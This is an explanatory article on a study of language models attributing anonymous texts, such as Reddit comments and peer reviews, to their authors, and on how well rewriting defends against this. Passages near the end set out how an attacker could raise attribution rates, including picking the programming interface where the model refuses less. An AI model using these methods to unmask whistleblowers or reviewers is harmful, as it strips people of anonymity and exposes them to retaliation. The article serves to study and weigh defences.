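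Longer reasoning before answering improved a model's accuracy most on Reddit accounts it had rated a little familiar. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Fable 5.2's accuracy on these accounts rose from 8% to 38%, though there were only 19 of them. It stayed at about 88% on very familiar accounts and rose from 0% to 8% on unfamiliar ones. Desai and colleagues compare this to recalling facts, where extra reasoning helps a model more with rare facts than with common ones.

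An ordinary whistleblower is somewhat safer because of this dependence on earlier writing. Office emails and staff memos are not normally in a model's training data, so the model has little by which to recognise an employee who has published nothing. But an employer could supply those emails along with a list of staff. The task would then be ordinary attribution again, with a much stronger attributor. Desai and colleagues deliberately gave the models no such help, so their figures don't cover this case.

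### When a model is confident

Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the new public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Anyone who acted only on these answers would correctly attribute about 22% of all the texts, or four fifths of the texts whose authors the model named correctly. The 2012 program, which had samples from all its bloggers, identified 10% of them at a similar level of reliability.

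The 87% depends on who wrote the texts, however. The model was wrong about 73% of the texts, and it stated at least 25% confidence in roughly one in 22 of those cases. Suppose an investigator submits 1,000 messages by people who have never published anything. If the model makes confident mistakes at the same rate, it will name an author with at least 25% confidence for about 46 of the messages, and all of those names will be wrong. Requiring 80% confidence would cut this to about four.

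Repeating the question is a weaker check. Fable 5.2 attributed the Reddit comments five times each and gave the same answer every time for about a third of them. Those answers were right 77% of the time.

Even when a model's answer is confident and normally reliable, the text could be a forgery. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a community and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. For 45% of the 166 users whom it had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of the imitations to the user being imitated. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, it may have relied on its own idea of how the person writes both times. The imitations might not fool other attribution methods or people who know the user.

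### What gives the author away

The models' explanations usually mention both style and content. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. According to the explanation, the content narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them. Such explanations are plausible but may not match how the model actually produced its answer.

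Changing the model's input is a better test. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, had labelled human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either the topic or the full text and asked it to name two people, one junior and one senior. An answer counted as correct if either person was among the paper's authors.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Correct |
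|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

An abstract was enough to find one of the paper's authors more than half of the time, even though the prompt included a statement that the question was not who had written the paper. An abstract describes a particular problem and approach, while five keywords describe a field in which hundreds of people may work.

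Desai and colleagues conclude from this comparison that topic alone doesn't explain the models' success. That is right, but the remaining 23 percentage points can't all be credited to style. A full paper also contains the authors' choice of data, technical preferences and citations of earlier work, sometimes their own. Because the experiment separates out only the topic, it can't distinguish the effect of wording from that of detailed content.

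Opus 5.5 named the writer of a journal review 28% of the time from the review itself, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. A paper's topic does little to identify its reviewer because an editor can choose among many qualified people.

The most obvious clue in a review is a reference to the reviewer's own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained one. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those and in 17% of the rest. Removing such references is good advice, but it would not have prevented the model from identifying most of the reviewers it named.

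### Rewriting the text

To test a defence, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, disguising the author's style while keeping the content and meaning the same. The older paraphrasing systems had the same aim but used much weaker models. Argon and Opus 5.5 then tried to name the author from each rewrite. The table averages the results for the two rewrites.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, before and after | Gemini 4 Argon, before and after |
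|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% → 15.6% | 40.7% → 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% → 10.4% | 10.0% → 6.9% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% → 14.8% | 23.5% → 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% → 16.3% | 18.6% → 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% → 31.4% | 31.7% → 25.0% |

Rewriting protected the private reviewers best, removing more than 60% of the correct answers. But only six people wrote those reviews, and two senior researchers wrote most of the ordinary ones, so the result may reflect a few habits that were easy to remove. On Reddit, where the comments came from hundreds of people, rewriting removed 38% of Opus 5.5's correct answers. On papers it removed about four out of 41, too few to show that rewriting had any effect.

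The comparison of keywords, abstract and full text helps explain why papers are so hard to disguise. A rewriter that preserves the meaning has to keep the problem, the approach and the results, which are what an abstract contains. If these are enough to point to an author in half of the cases, rewording every sentence will not hide that author. Stories are also hard to disguise, because their plots and themes survive rewording. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten.

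The attribution methods in the early experiments counted function words or letter combinations, which a writer could change without changing the argument. A language model can use the argument as evidence, so PAN's requirement that an obfuscated text be sound, meaning that it keeps the sense of the original, works against the writer.

### Reviews that an AI wrote

In the same paper, the models named the reviewer in only 1% to 4% of the 770 public reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated, while Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 45% of those Pangram labelled human. These figures might seem to contradict the point above, and a reviewer could easily conclude from them that passing a text through a chatbot is enough to hide who wrote it.

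However, the two groups of reviews differ in more than wording. If a model wrote a review from scratch, the opinions and the choice of what to criticise may also have come from the model, leaving little of the reviewer to recognise. The models may also have less information about people who have a chatbot write their reviews than about those who don't. The prompt also asked for a human author, which doesn't suit a text that no human wrote. In a follow-up test with Fable 5.2, about half of the replies that named nobody for a public review included a remark that an AI had written the text or helped with it.

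The rewriting experiment avoids these problems because it compares two versions of the same review. Among reviews that Pangram had not labelled AI-generated, Opus 5.5 named 36% of the reviewers from the originals and 25% from Argon's rewrites. The rewrites were also AI prose, but the model could still identify some reviewers because the ideas were still theirs.

### Defences and attacks left untried

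The experiment tested one rewriting model, following one instruction, in a single pass. A stronger rewriter might do better, especially if it could also generalise or remove revealing details. Desai and colleagues also did not test careful disguise by people. In the 2026 replication, volunteers who disguised their own writing reduced the accuracy of an older kind of attributor to about chance, but that attributor had no information about what the volunteers had published and did not use their opinions as evidence.

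They didn't try a rewriter that checks its own output either. A program could submit each draft to Opus 5.5 and keep editing until the model named somebody else, much as Mutant-X did with a random forest. It could also use the model's list of revealing features to decide what to change. Mutant-X's rewrites rarely fooled attributors it had not queried, and this program's might have the same limitation, but the experiment would be inexpensive to run.

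An attacker could also do more than these tests did. Fable 5.2, the best attributor in the study, was not tested on the rewritten texts. If rewriting removed the same share of its correct answers on Reddit as it did for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 would still name the user behind about 19% of the comments, more than Opus 5.5 did with the originals. The prompt also didn't mention that the texts had been rewritten. An analyst who suspected this could tell the model to ignore the wording and concentrate on the facts and opinions. The tests left out the ICML reviews, the largest and cleanest set, because the researchers' ethics approval didn't cover further experiments on them.

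Writers can't count on the models to refuse. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for only 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface, compared with 323 through Claude Code. A company can therefore make refusals far more common, but an attacker can choose the interface with fewer refusals. Deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, which have already been trained on them, but it might help against future ones if no other copies survive.

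A post that today's models can't attribute also may not stay anonymous for long. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and correctly attributed nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments.

### Anonymous peer review

Academic reviewers usually stay anonymous so that they can criticise a paper without fear of its authors, who may later judge the reviewers' job applications or grants. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, considers what would happen if models got much better at identifying reviewers from their writing. Some reviewers already sign their reports, but Weinberg describes this as mostly a privilege of senior and secure academics and doesn't expect many others to do the same. Universities might turn to alternatives such as crowd-sourced or AI-written reviews. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Weinberg quotes, thinks anonymous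 peer review "does not look like it will hold up any longer", because few people are qualified to review a given paper and small habits of style are enough to tell them apart.

Weinberg was quoting a version of the study in which the private reviews came from only six people. The ICML results support the same concern with more than 3,000 people. The results are weaker evidence about reviews written today, because many reviewers now use AI and the models rarely identify reviewers who let AI write the whole review.

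A reader replied to Weinberg that anonymous review in philosophy already depends partly on an honour system. Authors present their papers at conferences and post drafts online, so reviewers who want to know who wrote a submission can nearly always find out, and specialists often recognise an author from the topic and style. Earlier research supports this. In a 2003 study cited by Desai and colleagues, Hill and Provost identified a paper's authors 40% to 45% of the time from its citations alone.

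But this reply is about reviewers guessing authors, and the new threat is mainly to reviewers' anonymity. No conference talk or online draft reveals who wrote a review. Authors sometimes guess correctly, particularly when a reviewer insists that they cite certain papers, but the 2% that Opus 5.5 achieved from the topic alone suggests that knowing the field usually isn't enough. Authors also have a stronger motive than reviewers to find out, since they may be angry about a rejection.

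For now, senior reviewers are easier to identify than junior ones. Of the six people who contributed private reviews, Opus 5.5 recognised the two most senior in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23%. Junior researchers have published less, so the models have less of their writing to draw on. But a hostile author could harm them the most, and each paper they publish makes their next anonymous review easier to attribute.
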